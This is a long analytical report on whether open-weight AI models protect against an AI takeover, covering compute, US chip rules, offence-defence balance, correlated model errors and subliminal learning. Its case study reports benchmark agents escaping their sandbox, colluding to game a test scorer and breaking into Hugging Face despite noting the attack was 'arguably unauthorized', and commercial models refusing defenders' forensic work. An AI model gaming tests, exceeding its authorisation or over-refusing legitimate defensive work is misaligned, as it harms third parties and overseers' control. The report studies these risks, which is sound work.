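A server performing 10¹⁶ useful calculations a second would take about 60 years. The 69,000 servers in the table would take less than eight hours if they worked together perfectly, but in practice they would take longer. A developer also has to pay for the experiments and failed attempts behind each finished model. The leader's next model will need even more computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecasts that, if current trends continue, the largest training run within two years of its publication could use the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

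Outsiders can still improve a released model in more limited ways. The company Inferact trained a small add-on for K3 that guesses several tokens ahead, so K3 only has to check the guesses. vLLM reports that on 16 chips the add-on raised single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second, with no loss of accuracy. Inferact published the add-on, so anyone with suitable hardware can use it. For a defender short of chips, a speedup like this may help as much as more servers, although the leader can use similar methods on its own models.

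Fine-tuning can make a model better at one job, such as recognising intrusions into a hospital's network. Changing all the weights takes far more memory than running the model, because the computer also has to store the corrections and other working figures. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 terabytes for K3, which would take more than 20 servers. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Either way, fine-tuning usually adapts abilities that a model already has, so the defenders would still lack any general abilities the leader's newer model had gained.

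Distillation can narrow that gap by training a model on a stronger model's answers. It can also turn K3 into smaller, somewhat less capable models that run on cheaper machines. But to catch up with the leader this way, a developer needs access to the leader's model, and the leader can cut off that access or keep the model for its own staff. According to one of The Business Times' anonymous sources, Zhipu AI missed its November target for a new flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation.

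### Training spread over many small sites

People who each hold only a few servers could, in principle, train a better model together. This is difficult because chips in an ordinary training run have to exchange results after every step. At 16 bits per weight, a full set of updates to K3 is 5.6 terabytes, which would take more than 12 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Researchers reduce the amount of data they send by letting each site train alone for many steps and then exchange compressed updates.

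Some kinds of training are easier to spread across separate machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer strengthens whatever worked. Each machine can make attempts on its own and send back only the results. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 with contributors' computers in several parts of the world. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as K3, and Prime Intellect started from an open-weight model that Alibaba had published.

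Better communication methods would not solve the chip shortage. To match the largest data centre, about 35,000 hospitals would each have to dedicate two servers to training. For now, spreading training over many sites is more promising for adapting published models than for keeping up with the leader. That could change if reinforcement learning came to account for most of the computing in a frontier training run, or if a group of large cloud companies pooled their data centres.

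Publishing a model creates many new users but very few new competitors at the frontier. Alexander's revised view is a little too strong, but it is right on this point, which matters most for the hedge.

### When good answers need more computing

The value of holding weights also depends on how much computing a model needs for each answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) examined a shift from improving models with more computing during training to improving them with more computing during inference, when they work on a task. For example, a model might write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose the best. K3 launched with its maximum reasoning effort as the default.

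Ord's revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), works out that if a model needs 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can do only one-hundredth as many tasks at once, or the same number 100 times more slowly. Suppose each copy of K3 in the example above could handle 10 ordinary tasks at a time. The hospital could then handle 20, the small state 2,000 and the largest data centre 690,000. If each task needed 100 times the computing, the state could handle 20 and the data centre 6,900, while the hospital could not complete even one at the normal speed.

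Ord concludes that when models need a lot of inference, the benefits and harms of open weights both become somewhat less important, because a free download no longer saves the user most of the cost. For the same reason, stolen weights are less valuable to a thief who wants to run a model at scale. He makes an exception for people who need only a few excellent answers, such as someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. They could afford to spend heavily on each answer, and more models would be good enough for their purpose.

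Heavy inference could remove much of the protection that a release offers while leaving some of the danger in place. Defenders have to watch networks, repair software and check suspicious activity all the time, so a higher cost per task raises their costs more than those of an attacker, who may need to succeed only once.

Ord's argument depends on training stalling at about the level of GPT-5 while inference grows, but training has not stalled. Developers have since released much better models and are building larger sites to train the next ones. Extra inference also has limits. Ord cites research in which 10 times as much inference improved results by about the same amount as 3 to 10 times more training, with the gains often levelling off after a few tenfold increases. Extra inference helps most with long tasks and with tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.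 Much of computer security involves such tasks, so the problem may be worst in one of the fields where defenders would need open models most.

### Chip rules and the supply of open models

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so the hedge depends on Chinese companies having enough chips to train them. Some of these companies have been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which avoids the US ban on sending them to China. According to BIS (2026), the export control agency of the US Commerce Department, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through this kind of remote computing.

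*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule on remote access to advanced chips. A seller needs a licence to supply these chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It also formally removes an unenforced 2025 control on exporting certain model weights. American policy has thus moved from controlling weights towards controlling hardware, as Bostrom's argument would suggest.

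"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, about what 760 H100 chips provide. The H200 has the same rating, so a Chinese company could run about 47 copies of K3, at 16 chips each, and stay under the limit. But if each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 760 of them would need about two years for the K3 training run estimated above. The limit treats linked data centres as one, so a company could not easily avoid it by linking several small sites. The rule therefore restricts training new open models much more than running existing ones.

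People who spoke anonymously to The Business Times said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. One of them said the rule could also delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Such delays could have a large effect on the hedge. If a single developer supplied the best open models, and each was as close to the frontier at release as before, lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year would add three months to the average lag and six months to the longest.

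Chinese developers have some ways to adapt. On 23 November Zhipu AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times the size. If that is true, open models would be cheaper to train and run. The rule may also leave more chips for other users. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand, and the rent for a B300 fell 7 per cent from its level at the end of October, though the rule may not be the cause.

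Chips made in China are not yet an adequate substitute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that uses Huawei's Ascend chips and has an estimated 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

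## Test what defenders gain from open models

Even if a model arrives in time and runs on enough computers, it protects people only if it helps those resisting a takeover more than those attempting one. No real takeover attempt has tested this. The closest case so far is from July 2026, when AI agents acting without human direction broke into a company, and the company used an open-weight model to work out what they had done.

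### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking (OpenAI, 2026). The agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share open-weight models and data.

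The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI later reported, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic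 scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so several days of hacking could not have raised their scores.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was already using a language model to sort its security alerts, most of which are harmless. In an article for the cybersecurity training institute SANS, Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, explains that each early probe looked too minor to pass on to a person. The alerts revealed the intrusion only when considered together. The agents got deepest into the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day.

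The staff then had to find out what the agents had touched. The staff recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. That is about 160 actions an hour, day and night, and one person spending a minute on each would need more than seven working weeks to read them all.

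### Refusals that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face first tried commercial models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and malicious code, and the services' filters could not tell an investigator from someone preparing an attack.

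Anthropic had accepted some such errors in advance. The technology news site The Stack quotes it as saying on 30 June that it had deliberately set its filters to block some probably harmless requests. That may be a sensible policy for a service with millions of anonymous users, but it meant that a company under attack lost access to the tool when it needed it.

The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI had published about a month earlier, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the agents had reached, separate real damage from decoys, and decipher most of the code the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this took hours, while such an analysis would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen passwords and keys from passing through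 another company's computers.

The staff removed the agents through ordinary security work. They closed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Lee says they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies because they could not tell stray benchmark code from real malicious software. The only customer content the agents had read was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

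OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible. Its alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day to cancel some Hugging Face credentials, learned that they had already been cancelled, and only then realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI later let Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions.

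### How much the open model contributed

The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from controlling their own tools. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, and no provider could suspend its account halfway through. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial services.

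Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in an interview that attackers already use agents without guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He also believed at the time that humans were behind the attack and that his staff had caught it before those humans could step in. No humans were involved in the attack, so the incident provides little evidence of how the defence would have fared against a skilled person working with the agents.

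GLM-5.2 was useful to the defenders even though it was weaker than the model behind most of the attack. This is encouraging for the hedge. It suggests that a defender may not need to match the attacker at every task, since reading a record of a break-in is easier than carrying one out. But the agents made the defenders' job easier than a hostile system would have. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked hard to disguise their actions from the test's scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The agents were also sometimes cautious. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. An AI trying to seize power would have reason to erase the records, spread to other companies and leave itself a way back in.

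The defenders' work was also not the only reason the attack ended. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents, including every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, had reached the end of their test runs. The others had found little that would help them fool the scorer, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Nobody knows how well the company would have defended itself if the agents had kept going.

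Trusted access might have served Hugging Face just as well as an open model if OpenAI or Anthropic had granted it before July. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, with roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. They think the investigation would have been infeasible in the time they had without the model. They also found that it made errors they did not catch for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. Because copies of the same model had joined the attack, they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

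A defender who relies on trusted access needs the developer to be willing and able to help, which is a greater weakness in a takeover than in an ordinary break-in. In this case, the developer's own agents were the attackers, and the developer had not noticed. Lee also prefers a model the defender has already tested over a process for requesting exceptions, because the commercial models refused the work during the incident.

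### Whether equal access gives equal protection

Supporters of open weights often argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability. The industry letter that Microsoft published in July makes this argument about cybersecurity. The argument is a good reason to want defenders to have such models, but it does not show that defenders will be safe if both sides have them.

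Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined a general version of the problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. People could divide their share into 99 parts, each as large as the AI's. If they can use each part to copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, by symmetry each part should give them about as much influence as the AI has, and people should keep about 99 per cent of the total. The strategy-stealing assumption is that people can copy the AI in this way and can use the influence they gain for whatever they later decide they want.

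Open release makes the assumption more plausible in one respect by giving others a copy of the system that devises the strategies. But according to the argument, people can expect only a share in proportion to what they already have. If the leader holds 60 per cent of the computers that matter, copying its strategies perfectly would leave everyone else with 40 per cent, and the leader might be able to use its majority to take the rest. Everyone else would also be copying what the leader could do some months ago, because of the lag.

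People cannot copy some of an AI's strategies even with equal resources. An AI could threaten to release a disease, and people could not make the same threat in return because software does not get ill. People also need food, clean air and a stable climate, which an AI could do without if it had power and working machines. Christiano's argument also depends on having AI systems that faithfully serve their users. If nobody knows how to build such systems, the people opposing a misaligned AI would have nothing equivalent to its intelligence on their side.

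The symmetry is more convincing when the threat is a small group of people using an obedient AI, since the plotters are as vulnerable to disease and hunger as everyone else. But their main advantages would be surprise and the offices they already hold, and a downloaded model does not cancel either.

### What happens when both sides improve together

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of protecting against the attack. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more. Using simple models of land invasions and cyberattacks, they found that growing investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. In a land invasion, an army too small to guard the whole border leaves gaps, and a larger invading force can exploit more of them. Once the defending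 army can cover the border, extra soldiers on both sides mostly help the defender.

A stripped-down example shows why software might behave in the same way. Suppose a program has 10 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, the defender finds and fixes each one with probability *d*, and all these chances are independent. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which happens with probability

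1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))¹⁰.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender fixes | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 65 per cent |

The numbers are invented, but they show that giving both sides the same better tool can make break-ins more likely before it makes them less likely. In the last row the defender is only slightly behind, yet a break-in is about seven times as likely as in the row above. If real software is like this, defenders would get most of the protection only when their models are nearly as good as the attacker's, and an open model several months old may not be good enough.

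The example is too pessimistic because two copies of the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, so a defender who ran the model first would fix most of what an attacker with another copy could find. But it also makes defense look easier than it is by treating finding and fixing a flaw as a single step, and by keeping the number of flaws constant while AI systems write more and more code.

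### Why software and biology differ

Once a programmer has written a software fix, every user can have a copy almost at once and at almost no cost. In July the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment through flaws in a JFrog product, and the company then released a corrected version for all its customers. According to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), the release notes credit OpenAI's staff with finding eight flaws. But a fix protects only those who install it. Many hospitals and factories run old equipment that they cannot easily take out of service, and attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs.

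Buterin expects defenders to win in software in the long run. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) concedes that a highly capable bug-finder would do great harm if only attackers had it. But if such tools were freely available, developers would run them on every program before publishing it, leaving attackers nothing to exploit. He thinks some flaws would still survive in software that nobody considers critical and in programs whose authors have not worked out exactly what they want. He admits he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts.

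Defending against attacks is harder in biology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in July 2026 that a capable enough model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting people against it would take years even in the best case. His example of a fast defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Regulators approved the first of those vaccines less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, but producing and distributing enough for most of the world took much longer. If cases of a new disease doubled every five days without slowing, 100 cases would become 8 billion in a little over four months.

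A better model cannot remove most of this delay, because vaccine designers already work quickly and much of the time goes on trials, manufacturing and delivery. An attacker also has to do laboratory work, which AI may not speed up much, and this limits the danger somewhat. But the attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place, while the defence has to reach billions of people. So a widely available model that helped both sides equally could still leave the world less safe.

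Amodei presents this as a worry rather than a finding, and wants developers to test it for each model before release. Testing each model is more useful than a general rule about whether openness favours defence, because the same weights can help defenders in software and attackers in biology. The publisher cannot release one ability without the other unless it has removed the dangerous one in a way that later training cannot undo.

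### Making targets harder to harm

Buterin proposes strengthening defences through a programme he calls d/acc, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (2025). The programme would speed up technologies that protect people more than technologies that harm them, and spread control of the protective ones widely. He compares this to giving sheep armour instead of hunting every wolf. A world that relied on hunting down attackers would need a central power able to watch everyone, and a powerful AI might take over that apparatus and use it against the public.

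Against engineered diseases he proposes filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air, sensors that notice new viruses, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He supposes that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of four, early warning by three and stronger immunity by 1.5. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

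Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing that by 18 gives 0.83 new infections per case, so the outbreak would die out. The result depends heavily on coverage. If only half of all contacts took place in clean air, the factor of four would fall to 1.6 and the total to 7.2. Each person with measles would then infect about two others, and the disease would keep spreading.

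Buterin thinks such measures need only make an attack likely to fail at least in part, because an AI that already held a strong position would then have a reason not to try. For the defences to work, he says, local authorities must control physical security without all depending on the leading AI, that AI must be unable to hack every country's systems at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

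Most of this programme, such as installing air filters in a city, does not need open weights. Open models matter more for checking software and for what Buterin calls defensive AI. These are assistants that run on a person's own device, answer only to that person and warn about scams or manipulation. He sees spreading technology as important for keeping power in balance, but says that speeding up the most capable AI is not good merely because the developer publishes it.

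Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is possible. But he points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could give everyone body armour that worked. He puts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in the same category. It might be tolerable for weaker systems to be misaligned, but the most powerful ones would have to be trustworthy. If the leading AI had an army of robots, he argues, France would need to be able to defeat that army as well as have a power grid that nobody could hack.

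The Hugging Face case supports both of them. Hugging Face protected itself by securing its own systems, as Buterin would expect, without anyone having to track down the attackers. But according to OpenAI, other agents from the same tests went on attacking OpenAI's internal network from 13 to 19 July and gained full control of one group of its computers. They stopped when OpenAI began shutting down the tests. Hugging Face's open model could not have stopped them, because Hugging Face did not control the machines the agents were running on.

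People may also fail to build defences that they could build. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. Such an AI would use the same technology as those chatbots. In another comment, the researcher Abram Demski observed that advanced defences would come from AI. If the best systems were all on the side of the takeover, they could do poor work on defences against it.

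An open model from another developer could help people notice sabotage by the leading AI. Tom Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the most promising defensive projects and comparing their list with the leading AI's, because a glaring omission might reveal sabotage. People could put the same question to the open model. Kokotajlo doubted that an omission would convince anybody. He noted that AI companies neglect many worthwhile safety measures today, and few people take that as proof of bad intentions.

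### What a well-behaved AI is allowed to do

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that obedient AI systems could protect everyone from a system that had escaped control. (AGI is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) His reasons were that destruction is often easier than protection, as with pandemics, and that an obedient AI can do only what its owners and the law allow, a limit that doesn't bind a runaway AI.

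To defend effectively, an AI might have to enter other people's computers, monitor how they use their hardware, or act before anyone has proof of danger. Careful owners would hesitate to approve any of this, especially if they weren't sure they could trust their AI. They would be in serious trouble if they gave that much freedom to an AI that turned out to be misaligned.

The events of July were a small example of this imbalance. Commercial models refused much of the work of analysing the attack. One of the attacking agents, in reasoning that OpenAI published, noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and that the goal was still to find a solution. A few agents refused to take part, but hundreds carried on. Switching to an open model let Hugging Face avoid the commercial filters, but did not give the company the right to enter OpenAI's network and stop the agents there.

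Byrnes's objection would be weaker if governments and companies agreed in advance on who may act. Lee's post-mortem recommends, for example, that every AI agent have a named human owner and that someone have authority to shut it down without waiting for approval. Defenders who hold most of the world's computers can also follow rules and still succeed, just as a police force can obey the law and still catch people who break it. The argument therefore depends again on how resources are divided, and a small group of defenders with downloaded weights would have neither the computers nor the legal powers.

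The objection also applies to relying on any well-behaved AI, open or closed. A closed model with strict filters may be even less able to respond than an open one. If most powerful systems were closed and cautious, an escaped system might meet very little resistance at first.

### Flaws fixed and flaws exploited

For software, one could test the claim directly by comparing the number of flaws defenders have found and fixed using open models with the number of flaws attackers have exploited using them. Nobody seems to have published such a count for 2026, and the public cases do not settle the question.

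GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand an attack that had already happened, which is different from finding a flaw before anyone uses it. The eight flaws in JFrog's product are a better example of discovery, but OpenAI found them with closed models, some of them during an attack. As for attackers, the security company Sysdig said in July that it had documented the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out entirely on its own. Forlini reports that a later version targeted trained AI models, which are expensive to replace, on company networks. One cannot count this case against open weights without knowing which model the attackers used.

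Identifying the model behind an attack is hard. On 16 July Hugging Face wrongly thought that its intruder was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without any. If OpenAI had not come forward, people might still be citing the attack as an example of what criminals do with open weights.

The open models of early 2026 may also be a poor guide to the next ones. In August, OpenAI predicted that open models would soon be as capable of this kind of attack as its own had been, and within weeks GLM-5.3 proved strong at building sophisticated attacks. Most earlier evidence concerns models that could help with parts of an attack or a defence but not carry out all of either.

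For a useful count, researchers would record when someone with an open model found each flaw, when a fix became available, when most users had installed it, and when the first attack took place. The installation date matters most. Hugging Face could fix its own weaknesses within days because it controls its servers, but a hospital equipment maker might find a flaw just as quickly and need months to repair every device it has sold.

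## Check whether many copies would act as independent checks

A thousand copies of an open model protect people no better than one if the same weakness defeats them all. Altman hoped in 2015 that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one, but Bostrom found this argument weak. He wrote that having many AIs does not mean that any of them will act in people's interests, just as having many competing humans did little for the other hominid species alive at the time. If the AIs are copies of one template, or slight modifications of it, they may also all have the same control flaw.

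Bostrom expected openness to affect the variety of AI systems in two opposite ways. More developers would reach advanced AI at about the same time, but they would also find it easier to use the same code and algorithms. He could not say which effect would be larger. He was thinking mainly of shared code and research. Publishing weights makes systems more alike than sharing code and research does, because everyone who downloads the weights starts from the same model.

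How much the copies' independence matters depends on who is trying to take over. If a small group is using an obedient AI, defenders who use copies of the same model mainly have to worry about weaknesses that all the copies share and anything the maker has hidden in them. If a misaligned AI is trying to take over, they also have to worry that the copies share its goals.

### What a common flaw does to the odds

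Suppose that five organisations each rely on an AI model to resist a takeover, that any one of them could stop it, and that each fails with probability 0.2. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the failures are independent, all five fail with probability

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 0.03 per cent. Now add a 10 per cent chance that the five models have a common flaw that defeats them all. The chance that everyone fails becomes

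0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.1003,

or about 10 per cent, which is more than 300 times as high. With five more organisations, the chance that all fail independently would drop to about one in ten million, but the total would stay at 10 per cent. Halving the chance of the common flaw would halve the total.

One organisation holding out may not be enough to stop a takeover. If at least three of the five have to hold out, the takeover succeeds about 6 per cent of the time when failures are independent and about 15 per cent of the time with the common flaw.

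### How often different models make the same mistakes

Nobody can directly measure the chance that several models would fail together in a takeover, but researchers have measured how often models get the same exam questions wrong, which provides some evidence.

Some overlap is inevitable. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions, even if their mistakes are unrelated. A standard measure subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the most it could have been:

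(observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

If the two models match on 91 per cent of questions, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

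Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, random guessing would produce a match a third of the time, but the average across 71 models was 60 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes when different companies had built them. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company seems to have announced any connection between the models.

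Figures for pairs of models can still hide the danger, because the defence collapses only when every model fails. If three models each fail half of the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, all three might fail together a quarter of the time or never. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) therefore counted the questions that every model failed. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2.3 per cent. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent.

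The pattern also appears in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the errors of *n* forecasters have correlation *ρ*, their average forecast is about as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasts. That is about 1.2 independent forecasts for three models with a correlation of 0.77, and about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

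A majority vote may not correct the errors of a group like this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered only 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4 per cent. Mixing models does help in other tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also warns that different company names are weak evidence of independence, since companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, among 15 small models estimating rough quantities, those from the same family shared no more errors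 than those from different families.

Models that fail the same exam questions don't necessarily fall to the same attacks, let alone have the same goals. Most of these tests also use questions with fixed answers. But the trend is bad for the hedge, which depends on the most capable models available, because their mistakes overlap most.

Similar models may also be poor at checking one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. One of them, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67 per cent of a more accurate Llama model's. Across the nine markers, models more similar to the marker tended to get better marks, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A copy of a model used to watch the others will probably miss some problems that a different model would catch.

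Anyone choosing models for defence can run a version of Chen's test by putting all the candidates through the same set of realistic attacks and counting the attacks that every model misses. Even if no attack in a set of 300 gets past every model, the true rate of shared misses could be as high as about 1 per cent. The test would also reveal only unintended mistakes, because a model with a hidden purpose could pass it.

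### How many families the open models come from

Many of the open models on Hugging Face are adaptations of a few originals. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and their derivatives. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new derivatives came from Alibaba's Qwen family, up from 1 per cent in January 2024, and 11 per cent came from Meta's models. If five organisations had each picked one of that month's new derivatives at random, the chance that at least three of them picked a version of Qwen would have been 82 per cent.

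Qwen has kept its lead since then. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August, 2.6 times Meta's total, according to Constellation Research. Fortune reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Hugging Face and Alibaba presumably count different things.

These figures overstate the problem in one way. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which would be of little use against a frontier system. Use of large models is spread more evenly across developers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, DeepSeek's models produced 31 per cent of the text from leading open models in January 2026, and Xiaomi's produced 27 per cent.

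In a crisis, though, defenders would probably use a narrower range of models, because each would want the strongest open model it could run, and that is likely to be the same one for everybody. A government that wants variety would have to prepare several models in advance and accept that some are weaker than the best.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Models can also share a flaw because one learned from another. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls, although its training data never mentioned them.

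The proposed explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly shifts which numbers it produces. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction to the teacher's, and it acquires the preference too. A student with different starting weights would not be expected to move in that direction.

Later experiments mostly support this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models and compared them with control students whose teachers lacked the animal preference being tested. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students in one family showed a stronger preference than any control, and those students' chance of naming the teacher's animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, 14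 per cent exceeded every control, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. The effect can therefore cross between families, but it is much weaker.

Harmful tendencies can spread in the same way as a love of owls. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, gave teacher models a tendency to produce harmful answers and then used them to train student models on harmless prompts. The students picked up the tendency even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only scored it, so a developer can't make distillation safe just by reading the data.

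The training method also affects whether a student picks up a teacher's hidden trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a memory-saving kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues disagree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), where they found that anything that keeps the student close to its starting point tends to strengthen the effect. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible set of added weights named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for a student whose weights could all change. Training all the weights can also pass on a trait, but it usually needs far more data. Defenders who are short of chips would mostly use LoRA, which also appears to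 be the method most likely to pass on a hidden trait.

The main risk to the hedge comes from models in the same family. If a misaligned model produces training data for its successors, or for many adapted versions of itself, they may all become misaligned in the same way. A Chinese model trained on an American model's answers is less likely to inherit a trait through meaningless numbers, though it can still copy attitudes visible in the text. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski doubted that even thousands of leading AI companies would produce much variety, because they would all use similar methods and data.

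Askin and colleagues also found that training the misaligned models on a modest set of good answers, on almost any subject, brought the harmful behaviour close to zero. But they knew the behaviour was there and could measure it disappearing, whereas a defender would first need to notice it.

### What a hidden loyalty would do

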